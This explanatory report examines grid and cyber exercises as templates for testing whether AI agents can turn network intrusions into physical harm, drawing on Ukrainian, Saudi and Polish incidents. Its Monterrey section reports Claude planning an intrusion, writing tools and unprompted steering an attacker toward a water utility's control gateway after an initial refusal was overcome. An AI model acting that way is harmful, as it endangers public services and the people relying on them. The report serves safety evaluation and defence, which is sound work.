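# GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields as models for testing whether AI can turn a cyber intrusion into physical harm

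## What kinds of exercise are these, and why consider them for testing AI?

GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields are large recurring exercises in which organisations practise defending infrastructure against simulated attacks. Governments, utilities and armed forces use them to find out how their people would cope with a real attack. The exercises are worth considering for testing AI because their scenarios include both a break-in to a computer network and the effects on the services and machinery that depend on it. Tests of AI systems often examine these separately.

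GridEx is a security exercise for the North American electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) first held it in November 2011 and has repeated it every other year, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. Kovacs (2025) reported in *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* that gas, water and telecommunications companies joined the electric utilities in the latest edition.

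Cyber Storm covers many industries at once. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it every two years under a mandate from Congress. The first took place in February 2006, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports that the ninth, in April 2024, had over 2,200 players from companies, federal departments, US states and eleven partner nations. CISA planned a tenth for autumn 2026.

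The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), in Tallinn, has organised Locked Shields every year since 2010. In 2026, more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations formed 16 teams and faced about 8,000 attacks over two days (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). A CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan that players generally come from the military, government and the private sector (*Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026).

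### Scripted play, live fire and tabletop

In a hypothetical scenario, a pump fills the hilltop tank that supplies a town's water, and attackers have got into the water company's computers. Organisers could build an exercise on this scenario in several ways.

GridEx and Cyber Storm are mostly scripted exercises, in which participants respond to messages about simulated events. In an exercise of this kind, a duty engineer might be told that customers in the north of the town have no water and that the pump's status display has frozen. Nothing has happened to the pump, but the engineer does what the job would require on a real day, which may mean opening the response plan, calling colleagues and deciding whether to send someone to the site. CISA calls Cyber Storm IX a "functional exercise", meaning that people carry out their duties in a simulated emergency. The exercise "never touches live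 systems", according to the CISA announcement in HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026).

A live-fire exercise needs a working copy of the company's network. A red team of attackers breaks into the copy while a blue team of defenders tries to keep it running, and the pump in the copy stops only if someone stops it. Locked Shields is a live-fire exercise. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, describes blue teams defending "real systems" against attacks in real time. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) makes clear that these systems are virtualised, so the software works and the attacks are genuine, but they don't interrupt any town's water supply.

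In a tabletop exercise, the company's managers sit down together and a facilitator describes the situation: the pump has been out for six hours and the tank will be empty by tonight. The managers then discuss what to do, including who warns the hospital. *What is a cyber exercise*, a teaching page from the Finnish university JAMK, defines a tabletop as discussion only, without any equipment. Exercises can combine formats. GridEx VIII had two days of play followed by a day of tabletop discussion, the public power association APPA (2025) reported.

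In a live-fire exercise, the attack's success depends on the red team's skill against the blue team's, whereas in a scripted exercise or a tabletop, the scenario's writers decide that the attack succeeds and the players find out afterwards. This difference is the important one for anyone thinking about AI.

Scripted play therefore takes a lot of organising. The message to the duty engineer is an inject, a piece of simulated news, data or damage that reaches players at a set point and prompts them to act. Organisers record every inject in a master scenario events list, with its time and the response it is meant to prompt. A control cell releases the injects, watches what players do, and plays the people who are not taking part. If the engineer rings a newspaper, someone in the control cell answers as the reporter. A template from the earthquake-drill programme ShakeOut lists media reporters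 and next of kin as typical roles. During Cyber Storm IX, the control cell worked from CISA's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, while the players stayed at their own workplaces around the world.

Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, lists its contents as strengths, areas for improvement, how well participants performed the capabilities under test, and corrective actions. The report on Cyber Storm IX has eight findings, each with recommendations. For example, many organisations that use cloud providers were surprised by how little those providers can see of a customer's data during an incident. According to APPA (2026), NERC published its GridEx VIII report in March 2026, with recommendations for electricity companies and their partners in government and other industries.

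### What the organisers wanted to know

All eight of CISA's findings are about the responders: who understood their responsibilities, who reported what to whom, and how well they knew the federal arrangements for coordination. None is about how well the attackers, a fictitious group called NS9 Snakes, performed. There was nothing to rate because the group's success was scripted.

The organisers designed these exercises to train and prepare people, not to measure attackers. CISA's goal for Cyber Storm IX was to strengthen "cybersecurity preparedness and response capabilities", and it counted a "no-fault learning environment" among the exercise's achievements. Locked Shields is competitive and scored, but the 2025 redesign of its scoring system rewarded collaboration and resilience, which are defenders' qualities. Mart Noorma, then CCDCOE's director, said the exercise's strength lay in cooperation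 and in nations learning side by side. Older US guidance for single organisations has the same purpose. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) covers events that train staff, exercise plans and test systems.

The requirements of a good training event can conflict with those of a good measurement. A trainer can change the scenario halfway through if the players have stopped learning from it, and a team that does badly may still have learned a lot. Someone measuring an AI attacker needs a fixed starting state, an outcome that nobody has settled in advance, and a record of failures as careful as the record of successes. The exercises are a promising starting point for such a test, but they would need to be adapted first.

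### The pump and the tank

The machinery in the water company's story belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Office information technology (IT) handles the company's email and bills. The standard US reference on OT, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), describes OT in terms of control loops, and the tank is a very simple one.

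A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer beside the pump. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level the company wants. If the water is too low, the PLC starts the pump's motor, and once the water reaches the set point, the PLC stops it. This loop repeats without anyone having to watch, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

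The company probably has too many tanks to post an operator at each, so it uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software that lets operators monitor and control equipment remotely. The SCADA system in the control centre collects readings from every site at regular intervals (NIST gives five seconds and sixty seconds as examples) and displays them on a screen. An operator who wants a fuller tank before a hot weekend raises the set point from the control centre, and the PLC on the hill adjusts the water level to match.

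An intruder who changes a number in the billing system causes a wrong bill, but one who changes the set point makes a pump run. Most differences between OT and IT security follow from this, and NIST attributes many of them to the "direct effect on the physical world" that the logic in OT has. The incidents it lists include unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, which can damage equipment or endanger life, and false information on operators' screens, which can hide such a change or lead the operators to make a harmful mistake.

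Even so, controlling the pump doesn't by itself cause harm. Whether the town suffers depends on how much water the tank holds, how fast people use it, whether a separate safety device cuts in when the level passes a limit, and whether an operator gets suspicious and drives up the hill to look. None of these are facts about computer networks, and NIST observes that working out what a compromised controller would do to a physical process often requires experts in OT to talk with experts in that process.

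### Dangerous-capability tests, and what falls between them

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI system could do serious harm if a user wanted it to, or if the system itself pursued that end. The tester picks a task that stands in for the harm, sets it in a sealed environment, and records how far the system gets. A worrying result can lead the developer to add safeguards, restrict who may use the system, or hold it back before harm occurs. Success shows that the system has the ability, at least under the test conditions, but failure is less conclusive because the system may only have needed better tools, clearer instructions or more time.

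The subject of a cyber skill test is usually an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. The tester places the agent on a cyber range, an isolated network for practising or measuring attack and defence, and typically counts the attempt as a success if the agent reaches a certain file or takes control of a certain machine.

Suppose the machine is the water company's SCADA server. An agent that takes it over gets full marks, and the test ends at the point where harm to the town might begin. The score doesn't show whether the agent could have picked out the tank's level from the hundreds of other values on the server, or foreseen that a safety device would stop an overflow. A written exam in water engineering would cover some of this, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can use its engineering knowledge during a break-in.

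Testing the two skills separately can overstate or understate the danger, because neither score measures whether an agent can combine them. An agent might do well on both tests and still fail to combine the skills, which is a separate task. Or it might get unremarkable scores on both and still damage a badly defended plant, where an attack takes little of either skill.

AI adds a further reason to worry about this. If human attackers need the same conversation between two kinds of expert that NIST recommends to defenders, the difficulty of bringing those experts together has presumably protected some plants. A general-purpose AI model has trained on text about both network intrusion and pumps, so one system might supply both kinds of expertise. This is only a hypothesis. A model that can explain water hammer when asked may never apply that knowledge during a long attack, and a particular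 plant has quirks that no textbook records. A test could settle the question, but only if it covers hacking and engineering together.

Exercises whose scenarios already run from the network to its consequences are therefore appealing. The Cyber Storm IX scenario began with badly configured cloud services and ended with slow food deliveries and payment failures at grocers. The targets at Locked Shields include power grids. In the scripted exercises, however, the organisers supply the connection between the intrusion and its effects. A player who learns from an inject that a pump has stopped has not had to work out that it could be stopped, or how.

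### Three meanings of "making the link"

Asking whether an AI system "makes the link" between a hacked network and physical harm involves at least three questions, which can have different answers.

One question is whether the AI system recognizes that an intrusion could cause physical harm. A tester can tell it that an intruder has an account on the water company's SCADA server, ask for an assessment, and see whether it mentions only stolen data or also that the tank could run dry and the hospital lose pressure. This test can be done in writing, without a network, so scripted play suits it well. Recognition alone poses little danger, and defenders would want it in an AI system working for them.

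Execution is the agent's ability to carry the attack through, from the first foothold to a change in the tank that lasts long enough to matter. Questioning the agent can't establish this ability. Testing it requires working systems and a physical process, real or simulated, that responds to what the agent does. Execution also doesn't require recognition, since an agent told to change a particular value may do so without knowing that the value controls a pump.

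The remaining question is whether the system heads for physical equipment without being asked. To test this, the tester gives the agent a goal that does not mention the pump, such as mapping the company's office network, and leaves a route to the pump's controls open. This tests the agent's inclination, whereas the execution test concerned its ability. Ordering the agent to cut off the town's water would spoil the test, because the agent would then be following instructions. An agent that tries every route will eventually reach the controls, so what it does there is better evidence of its inclination than the fact that it got in.

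The answers call for different responses. If an agent can carry out such an attack but does so only when instructed, the pressing problem is controlling who can instruct it. If it seeks out the pump without being told to, it is dangerous even when the water company is using it.

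## How does a digital intrusion become physical harm?

To cut off a town's water by computer, an attacker has to complete five steps, or links. The attacker enters the water company's office network, crosses into the OT network, gains usable control of a device such as the pump's PLC, and uses it to cause a lasting physical effect. That effect then has to reach people, as when the water tank runs dry and the hospital loses pressure. A link holds if the attacker completes it and breaks if something stops the attacker there.

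Specialists often divide the path into fewer steps. Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee's "ICS Cyber Kill Chain" (2015), a model of attacks on industrial control systems (ICS), has two stages. Intruders first break in and learn their way around, then develop, test and carry out an attack on the industrial process. Under this scheme, an intruder who finishes only the first stage has breached an industrial system but not yet attacked it. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) applies the scheme to a real blackout. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats.) The five links split the two stages further and add harm to the public, because the kill chain ends with the effect on the plant's operations.

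### What commonly stops an attacker

The office network is usually the easiest part. Hundreds of employees open email, and an intruder needs only one to open a malicious attachment. A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, stops many intruders who have only a stolen password, but attackers in both Ukraine and Poland found remote connections that lacked this check.

Separating the business network from the operational technology (OT) network makes it harder for an intruder to reach industrial equipment. A careful company allows few connections between the two and monitors them. It can rarely eliminate them, because engineers want to work on equipment remotely and managers want production figures. An intruder with the right password could use any of these connections to enter the OT network.

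An intruder who reaches the control systems faces unfamiliar equipment, because these systems differ by manufacturer, region and plant. European and North American grid operators generally use different communication standards to command their substations, so attack software written for one grid may have no effect on another.

Automatic protection and human operators limit the physical effect of an intrusion. An overflow pipe works whatever the PLC commands, and an operator can switch a stopped pump to manual control.

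After that, spare capacity protects the town. If a tank holds two days' water, a six-hour stoppage means paying for repairs, but the town doesn't run out of water.

### Two power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the office networks more than six months earlier through malicious email attachments, then stolen passwords and crossed into operational technology (OT) over the companies' own remote connections. Each company managed distribution with a different system, and the attackers learned to operate all three. SANS and E-ISAC considered this long study a greater strength than any of the attackers' tools.

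According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), several people at remote computers opened breakers, the switches that interrupt current, at three Ukrainian power companies within half an hour. A US government team interviewed staff at six organisations in Ukraine, and their accounts agreed, but the team could not examine the technical evidence itself. The attackers used malicious software, which attracted much of the publicity, to gain access and slow the repair, not to open the breakers. They also disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, so control rooms could not switch the power back on remotely, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

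All five links were present, but the harm was still modest. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the national power system as low, but said the companies would probably rate it high or critical. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

The next attack came on 17 December 2016, when a substation in Kyiv lost power shortly before midnight. This time software operated the breakers. In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018) reconstructed the weeks before the blackout from logs and forensic data. The attackers were in the office network by October and in the OT network by early December. Until the last step they relied mostly on stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools, techniques that Slowik thought "even a junior penetration tester" would recognise. Only the software for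 commanding grid equipment required specialised knowledge.

Recovery was quicker than in 2015. Restoration, again under manual control, began after 30 minutes according to slides from Slowik (2018), and power returned after just over an hour according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*.

The attackers probably hoped to cause more than a blackout, because they also tried to disable protective relays, devices that cut the current when it becomes dangerously high. Slowik, who worked for the industrial security company Dragos, believes they expected engineers to restore power to equipment that no longer had this protection, which would physically damage it. This is an inference from the order of the attackers' steps, although a reasonable one. The attempt failed because of a programming mistake. Even without the mistake, SecurityWeek reports,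 Slowik was unsure that damage would have followed, because transmission networks have other safeguards. The intrusion cut power for about an hour but did not cause the damage the attackers may have intended, which might have lasted months.

### Triton and the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant targeted its safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that automatically halts the process when conditions become unsafe. E&E News identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh and reports that the attackers entered through a badly configured firewall, then moved through the corporate computers into the plant's operational technology (OT). They were in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written at the US research organisation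 MITRE.

The attackers' software, now known as Triton, could reprogram the safety controllers to let a dangerous condition continue. When the attackers used it, an internal check on the controllers failed and the safety system shut the process down. An indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that this happened twice. Nothing broke and nobody was hurt, but the owner lost production and money.

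The attackers achieved both entry and crossing here. Control of the device is harder to judge. They could alter the safety controllers but could not make them behave as intended, so they seem to have had access without usable control. The refinery stopped, which was a physical effect, but the safe one. If the controllers had failed silently, the plant would still have had any physical barriers its engineers had built. Jeffries and colleagues give relief valves and dikes around hazardous material as examples.

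The specialists who supported the safety system did not at first suspect an attack, and the company called in cybersecurity experts only after repeated failures. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) found that the malware was so closely matched to its target that it probably posed no immediate threat to the manufacturer's other customers.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security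 companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers broke the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and command the sites. The operators lost contact, but the farms kept generating, so the power supply was unaffected. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. It adds that the grid would have stayed stable at that time even if all 30 sites had gone offline, so spare capacity was a further safeguard.

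The large heat and power plant fared better. Intruders had been in its network for long stretches of 2025 and had shown a close interest in its industrial systems, but on the day of the attack they tried to destroy data. Security software stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines. CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written part of the file-destroying script used against the manufacturer. That part looked like a faster way to ruin files but was slower in practice.

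For seven months, the public believed that the attack had destroyed equipment and data but had not stopped any power or heat production. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported that the attackers had stopped a steam turbine at a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

The attackers reached this plant from a wind farm. Both sites had devices on a private mobile network that the grid operator managed. A configuration error let any device on that network connect to any other, so the attackers entered the plant's OT without going through its office network. They explored for a week over Christmas. On the morning of 29 December, they stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them, which shut down the turbine and the plant's process water treatment.

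The operators began to recover the controllers at about 7:30, half an hour after the attack took effect, by wiping them and reloading saved copies of the control programs. The attackers were still in the network at the time. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers had usable control and caused a real physical effect, but the operators ended it before it could harm the public.

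The plant first blamed a contractor whose engineers were doing maintenance at the time, and it reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day.

### Claude and the Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used an AI model there. The intrusion was part of a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and also hit 11 government organisations, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security researchers recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in late February and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility.

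Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. They show that the intrusion involved two commercial AI systems. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, testing and revising them as results came in. One toolkit was 17,000 lines long. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote structured summaries in Spanish.

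A person remained in charge, setting the tasks, giving Claude feedback on its tools and, as Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports, persisting after Claude at first refused to help. Gambit's chief strategy officer told reporters that the AI produced thousands of reports advising the human operator which internal targets to attack next. That account covers the whole campaign, but it suggests that a person read the recommendations and acted on them at least some of the time.

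At the utility, the attacker asked Claude to gather information across the internal office network. Claude found a server that ran a gateway between the office network and OT, with software for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems and, in Dragos' assessment, showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude identified the gateway and judged it a valuable target because it was probably close to the utility's operations. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude recommended it as a priority.

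The gateway's login page asked for a single password. Claude read the supplier's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing. Every guess failed, so the attacker did not get through the gateway into OT and moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached a control system or gained a view of the utility's industrial operations.

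Claude built its tools from publicly documented methods, and Dragos concluded that AI models of the time gave attackers no new abilities against OT. Claude's speed did impress the company's analysts. It picked out the gateway within hours of getting access to the office network, whereas a person would normally need considerably longer to map the network and rank its contents. Dragos also argues that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about OT, and that an AI model can direct the larger group towards industrial targets.

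Dragos sells industrial security, which is a good reason to be wary of its advice. It tells utilities that prevention alone will not be enough and that they need monitoring and detection inside their OT networks, which is the kind of product it offers. Its findings are more believable, because a company that only wanted to alarm its customers would be unlikely to stress that the attack used familiar methods and failed. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the water industry's threat-sharing body, WaterISAC, also describes such attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but it relies on Dragos' account and so can't confirm it.

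Both AI companies banned the accounts involved. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules, but Dragos found that GPT models had processed the stolen data. Perhaps the tools allowed this because sorting and summarising data looked harmless.

The Monterrey case is strong evidence that an AI model can recognise a path from an office network to physical equipment. It is weaker evidence that a model will seek out such equipment on its own, because Claude was already helping an attacker look for targets, and a gateway to a city's water system is an obvious one. The case doesn't show whether Claude could have done physical damage, because the password blocked access. Answering that question requires experiments with AI agents and industrial controllers.

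### Access, effect and harm

The attackers had some access in all of these cases, but the public lost a service only in Ukraine. In the Triton attack, they reached the most sensitive controllers at the Saudi plant. An AI test that gives full marks for taking over a controller would therefore score Triton as highly as the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

A physical effect does not always cause harm. The Polish turbine stopped, but 50,000 people stayed warm because the operators had backups and used them quickly. If a tester simulates a turbine with no operators or reserve supply, an AI agent that stops the turbine can keep it off indefinitely, and the attack will look worse than it would on a working plant. A tester can leave those defences out to save money, but should then claim only that the agent stopped a turbine.

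Stopping a machine is much easier than making it do something dangerous. The attacks that worked in Ukraine and Poland opened breakers or halted controllers. Attempts on protective equipment had mixed results. In Kyiv, a programming mistake by the attackers left the relays working, and in Saudi Arabia the attackers' software triggered the shutdown it was meant to prevent. CERT Polska found that attackers disabled protective relays in two cases at the Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating. An AI agent might be good at correcting mistakes like the one in Kyiv, given how quickly Claude revised its tools in Mexico. But on a live safety system, each failed attempt can shut the plant down and bring in investigators, so fast revision is most useful to an attacker who can rehearse elsewhere. SANS and E-ISAC were highly confident that the 2015 attackers had tested their methods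 before using them. Giving an agent a practice copy of the equipment could change its result a great deal, so testers have to decide beforehand whether to provide one.

Real cases also give an incomplete picture of how often each link breaks. Staff at both the Saudi plant and the smaller Polish plant at first treated the attack as an ordinary fault, and CERT Polska recognised the Polish attack partly because other sites were attacked the same day. An attack on a single plant that was stopped at the same point could easily have been recorded as a contractor's mistake.

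## How does GridEx combine cyber and physical attack?

GridEx combines cyber and physical attack by having the same fictional enemy carry out both. In the organisers' scenario, hackers break into utilities' computers while people on the ground damage substations and communications sites, and the players have to keep the electricity on while dealing with both.

### Two days of play and a day of discussion

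The organisers call the two days of scripted play Distributed Play because utilities and their partners take part from their own workplaces. In the Executive Tabletop that follows, industry executives and senior government officials discuss an emergency too large for any one company to handle. GridEx VIII ran from 18 to 20 November 2025, according to APPA.

GridEx splits the work as it would be split in a real emergency. A control-room operator might have to run a substation that has stopped sending readings, and a communications officer might have to answer a false rumour about how long the power will be off. Neither can decide which region gets scarce spare transformers or ask the government to use its emergency powers, so the tabletop covers those decisions.

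Before GridEx V in 2019, CyberScoop reported that players would face fuel shortages, compromised customer payment systems and copycat attacks, and that the exercise would test an emergency order from the US energy secretary for the first time. According to HSToday, that year's tabletop exercise dealt with restoring the grid after a combined cyber and physical attack on electricity and natural gas. Many power stations burn gas, so damage to the gas supply can prolong a blackout even where the power lines are intact.

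Much of this had precedents. Hackers had hit the payment systems of US gas companies in April 2018, and CyberScoop noted that the group behind the Triton attack had targeted the power industry's suppliers. The writers build a scenario largely from events that have happened somewhere, which makes each event believable but doesn't show that one attacker could cause them all in the same week.

### How a utility adapts the script

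The E-ISAC, the part of NERC that runs GridEx, writes the overall story and a master scenario events list. Planners at each utility then choose events from the list and rewrite them to suit their own equipment and staff.

*Controlled chaos* (Fladhammer, 2025), an article on the news site of the electricity cooperative Minnkota, describes how this worked at the cooperative, which has equipment in North Dakota and Minnesota. The planners started in January for an exercise in November. Specialists from within the cooperative helped tailor the injects, and co-organiser Brandon Trontvet called them "integral in putting the finer details in". More than 100 people played, about 30 of them from the smaller cooperatives that deliver Minnkota's electricity to homes. Theresa Allard, the other organiser, sent out injects during the exercise to keep the game moving.

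The finer details matter because a general inject is easy to answer. If an inject on the shared list has a substation lose contact with the control room, a player can reply that the utility would send a crew. A local planner can name the substation, add that it supplies a hospital, and send the message when the nearest crew is two hours away at another fault. The player then has to choose, and may discover that nobody has written down who makes that choice.

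Minnkota also brought in county emergency managers, a state intelligence centre, the Grand Forks Air Force Base and MISO, which runs the transmission grid across much of the central United States. In earlier exercises, Allard said, players might have announced that they would call the county without doing so. A real person can be busy, misunderstand the request or lack the authority that everyone assumed they had.

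Some planners use simulators as well as messages. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx, coordinated five earlier editions at the Connecticut control centre of the utility Eversource and developed "full-fidelity simulator scenarios" for them, according to Gate 15 (2026). Control-room simulators generally calculate how the grid responds to what operators do, so a bad decision can overload a simulated line even if no one wrote an inject about it. The planner still chooses the initial fault, but part of the outcome then depends on the players.

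Small utilities can get a reduced version. Graham's *GridEx VIII*, an article for the regional reliability organisation MRO, describes "GridEx-in-a-Box", a package with two short scenarios, one on physical security and one on cyber security, each with a shortened events list. Planners pick the injects that fit their systems. There is also a tabletop exercise made up of slides and facilitator notes.

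The package helps utilities train their staff and meet NERC's security standards. One standard requires utilities to test their incident response plan at least every 15 months. An exercise held every two years can't meet that requirement alone, so Graham suggests using the smaller tools in the years between.

The E-ISAC could divide the package neatly, which suggests that the physical damage in GridEx does not depend closely on the hacking. If it did, a physical scenario without any hacking would make little sense. The physical scenario works on its own because a crew repairing a damaged transformer does much the same job no matter who damaged it or how.

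Letting each utility adapt the GridEx scenario improves the training but makes the results less reliable as a measurement. Two utilities that both report a smooth response may have faced problems of very different difficulty. A planner who knows where the utility is weak can aim an inject at that weakness, or avoid it to spare colleagues embarrassment.

### GridEx VII: from ransomware to a bomb

The seventh exercise, in November 2023, is the best documented. NERC's *GridEx VII Lessons Learned Report* describes Distributed Play in five phases, called moves, which grew steadily more violent. The scenario began with ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) and the loss of data links. Gunfire at substations and a disinformation campaign followed. Towards the end, a bomb exploded at a telecommunications site.

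The order of the events makes each one harder to handle than it would be alone. Grid operators depend on a constant flow of readings. Without the data links, they may have to telephone people at the substations and ask what the meters show. Gunfire then makes it dangerous to send anyone there. Disinformation leads worried customers to call, which fills the phone lines, and it makes true reports harder to pick out. Damage to a telecommunications site threatens the phone service that operators now need to replace the lost data links.

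The GridEx scenario connects its cyber and physical events mainly through timing and a common purpose, because attackers can shoot at a transformer or plant a bomb without a computer. The hacking makes the physical damage harder to see and slower to repair, but doesn't cause it. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 similarly used some of their tools to prolong a blackout they had caused by other means.

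An AI system could also contribute to physical harm by helping to blind a control room while people attacked the equipment. A test that counted only machines stopped by a cyberattack would miss this contribution.

The Executive Tabletop had its own four-act script. In one act, the executives learned of an incident that "may or may not be related" to the cyber failure in the scenario. This is the exercise's most interesting inject for testing whether a player connects a hacked network with physical events, because here the organisers did not say whether the two were connected.

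The doubt is realistic, since staff at the Saudi petrochemical plant and at the smaller Polish heat and power plant first took an attack for an ordinary fault. Executives who make that mistake might leave an attacker free to strike again. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because equipment fails every day and some of it will fail by coincidence during a cyberattack. Executives who assume that every failure is part of the attack might shut down sound equipment or blame a foreign state for a failure caused by a worn part.

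Executives in a tabletop don't have to determine what caused an incident. They can discuss what they would do for each possible cause. This is probably the more useful skill, since a real investigation can take months and power has to be restored sooner. But an ambiguous inject has a correct answer only if its writer has privately decided what caused the incident. Otherwise, a facilitator can judge how sensibly the players reasoned, but not whether they were right.

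Players also know they are in a security exercise, which is a big hint that staff don't have on an ordinary working day. A technician who sees a display freeze during GridEx will think of hackers at once, but may well suspect a loose cable at any other time. Spotting attacks during the exercise is therefore weak evidence that people would spot them outside it. An inject that might have an innocent cause restores only some of the doubt.

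### GridEx VIII: Crimsonia, a football tournament and drones

In the 2025 scenario, a hostile state called Crimsonia released two pieces of malware, Icy Gunk and Group Think, while spreading misinformation and coordinating physical threats across the country. The story was tied to a fictional version of the football World Cup that North America was about to host. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists a sporting event, drones and military threats in its headline summary. Minnkota's players also faced supply disruptions and people attacking the grid with chainsaws. According to Fladhammer, the chainsaws were based on real attacks on power equipment.

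More than 370 organisations took part, up from about 250 in 2023. Graham reports that participation by small and medium utilities rose by 70 percent and that more Canadian organisations joined. The easier formats probably account for part of the increase, so the number of organisations ready for a full two-day exercise may have grown less than total participation.

The clearest finding was that players could do very little about drones. In one scenario, Utility Dive reported, several drones targeted a transformer station and a nuclear power station's switchyard, the outdoor equipment that connects the power station to the grid. US aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft and, with few exceptions, forbid bringing one down. Utilities can use detection equipment to learn what normally flies near their sites, but NERC's spokesperson, Kimberly Mielcarek, said that they can deal with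 a drone only once it is on the ground, "which is often too late". Players also complained that government agencies gave differing guidance on which laws apply to detection and which technology a utility may use.

In its report of 2 March 2026, NERC recommended that the US and Canadian governments work with industry to identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones, and make clear what help government would give. It also asked agencies to clarify their guidance. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security firm with a commercial interest in the subject, told Utility Dive that a defence act signed in December 2025 had already widened the powers of state and local police to detect and stop drones. Utilities were still asking for permission to intercept drones over their own sites.

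This finding holds up well even though the attack was fictional, because a utility that is not allowed to touch a flying drone has that problem whether the drone belongs to Crimsonia or to a careless hobbyist. The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is or how much damage it would do. Melissa Swisher of SkySafe, another drone-security company, said that most drone incidents near critical infrastructure so far appear to be surveillance.

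NERC also recommended that reliability coordinators, the organisations that oversee the grid across regions, work with the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which industry leaders deal with the federal government. According to ThreatBeat, the aim is to make sure that the two can still coordinate in a large-scale emergency. If they lose contact, officials may make national decisions based on old information about the grid.

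GridEx IX will take place in 2027. Registration was open by October 2026, according to Gate 15, and APPA notes that the GridEx VIII report includes the organisers' planned improvements for GridEx IX. Minnkota's planners expected to finish analysing their own results in January 2026, take a short break and then start again.

### What the organisers can see

GridEx's organisers cannot see most of the exercise. At GridEx VII, they could not observe play inside the utilities and relied on what the utilities told them afterwards. Of 252 organisations, 82 answered NERC's survey, and there is no reason to assume that the exercises at the other 170 went the same way. A utility whose exercise went badly might have been either more or less likely to respond.

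Even the number of players is largely an estimate. NERC's press release, *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, states that more than 15,000 people took part, but according to a footnote in the full report, the organisers extrapolated that figure from 70 survey responses. If they multiplied the average response by the number of organisations, those 70 had about 60 players each, or some 4,200 in total, and the other 11,000 or so were never counted. Large utilities with full-time exercise planners may be more likely than small ones to return a survey, in which case the true total would be lower.

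The uncertainty also makes it hard to measure the exercise's growth. HSToday put participation in GridEx V at more than 7,000, which suggests that the exercise doubled in size within four years, but an estimate this uncertain can't establish that. The number of organisations is a better guide to growth, since the organisers can count them much more easily.

Utilities keep fuller records for themselves. Minnkota gave its players "Aha!" cards for writing down lessons as they occurred to them, and collected more than 80, along with answers to its own survey. Allard said that many of the suggestions were achievable and concerned documentation, coordination, criteria and processes. A card written during play should be more reliable than a survey answer written later, because the player has had less time to forget or tidy up what happened. But cards record only what players noticed, so someone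 who missed the crucial alarm won't write one about it.

These methods suit the purpose, because a utility that learns it has no written procedure for working without data links can write one without a statistically sound sample. The records are much less useful for finding out how often responders succeed, how long they take, or which kinds of attack defeat them.

### What the script decides

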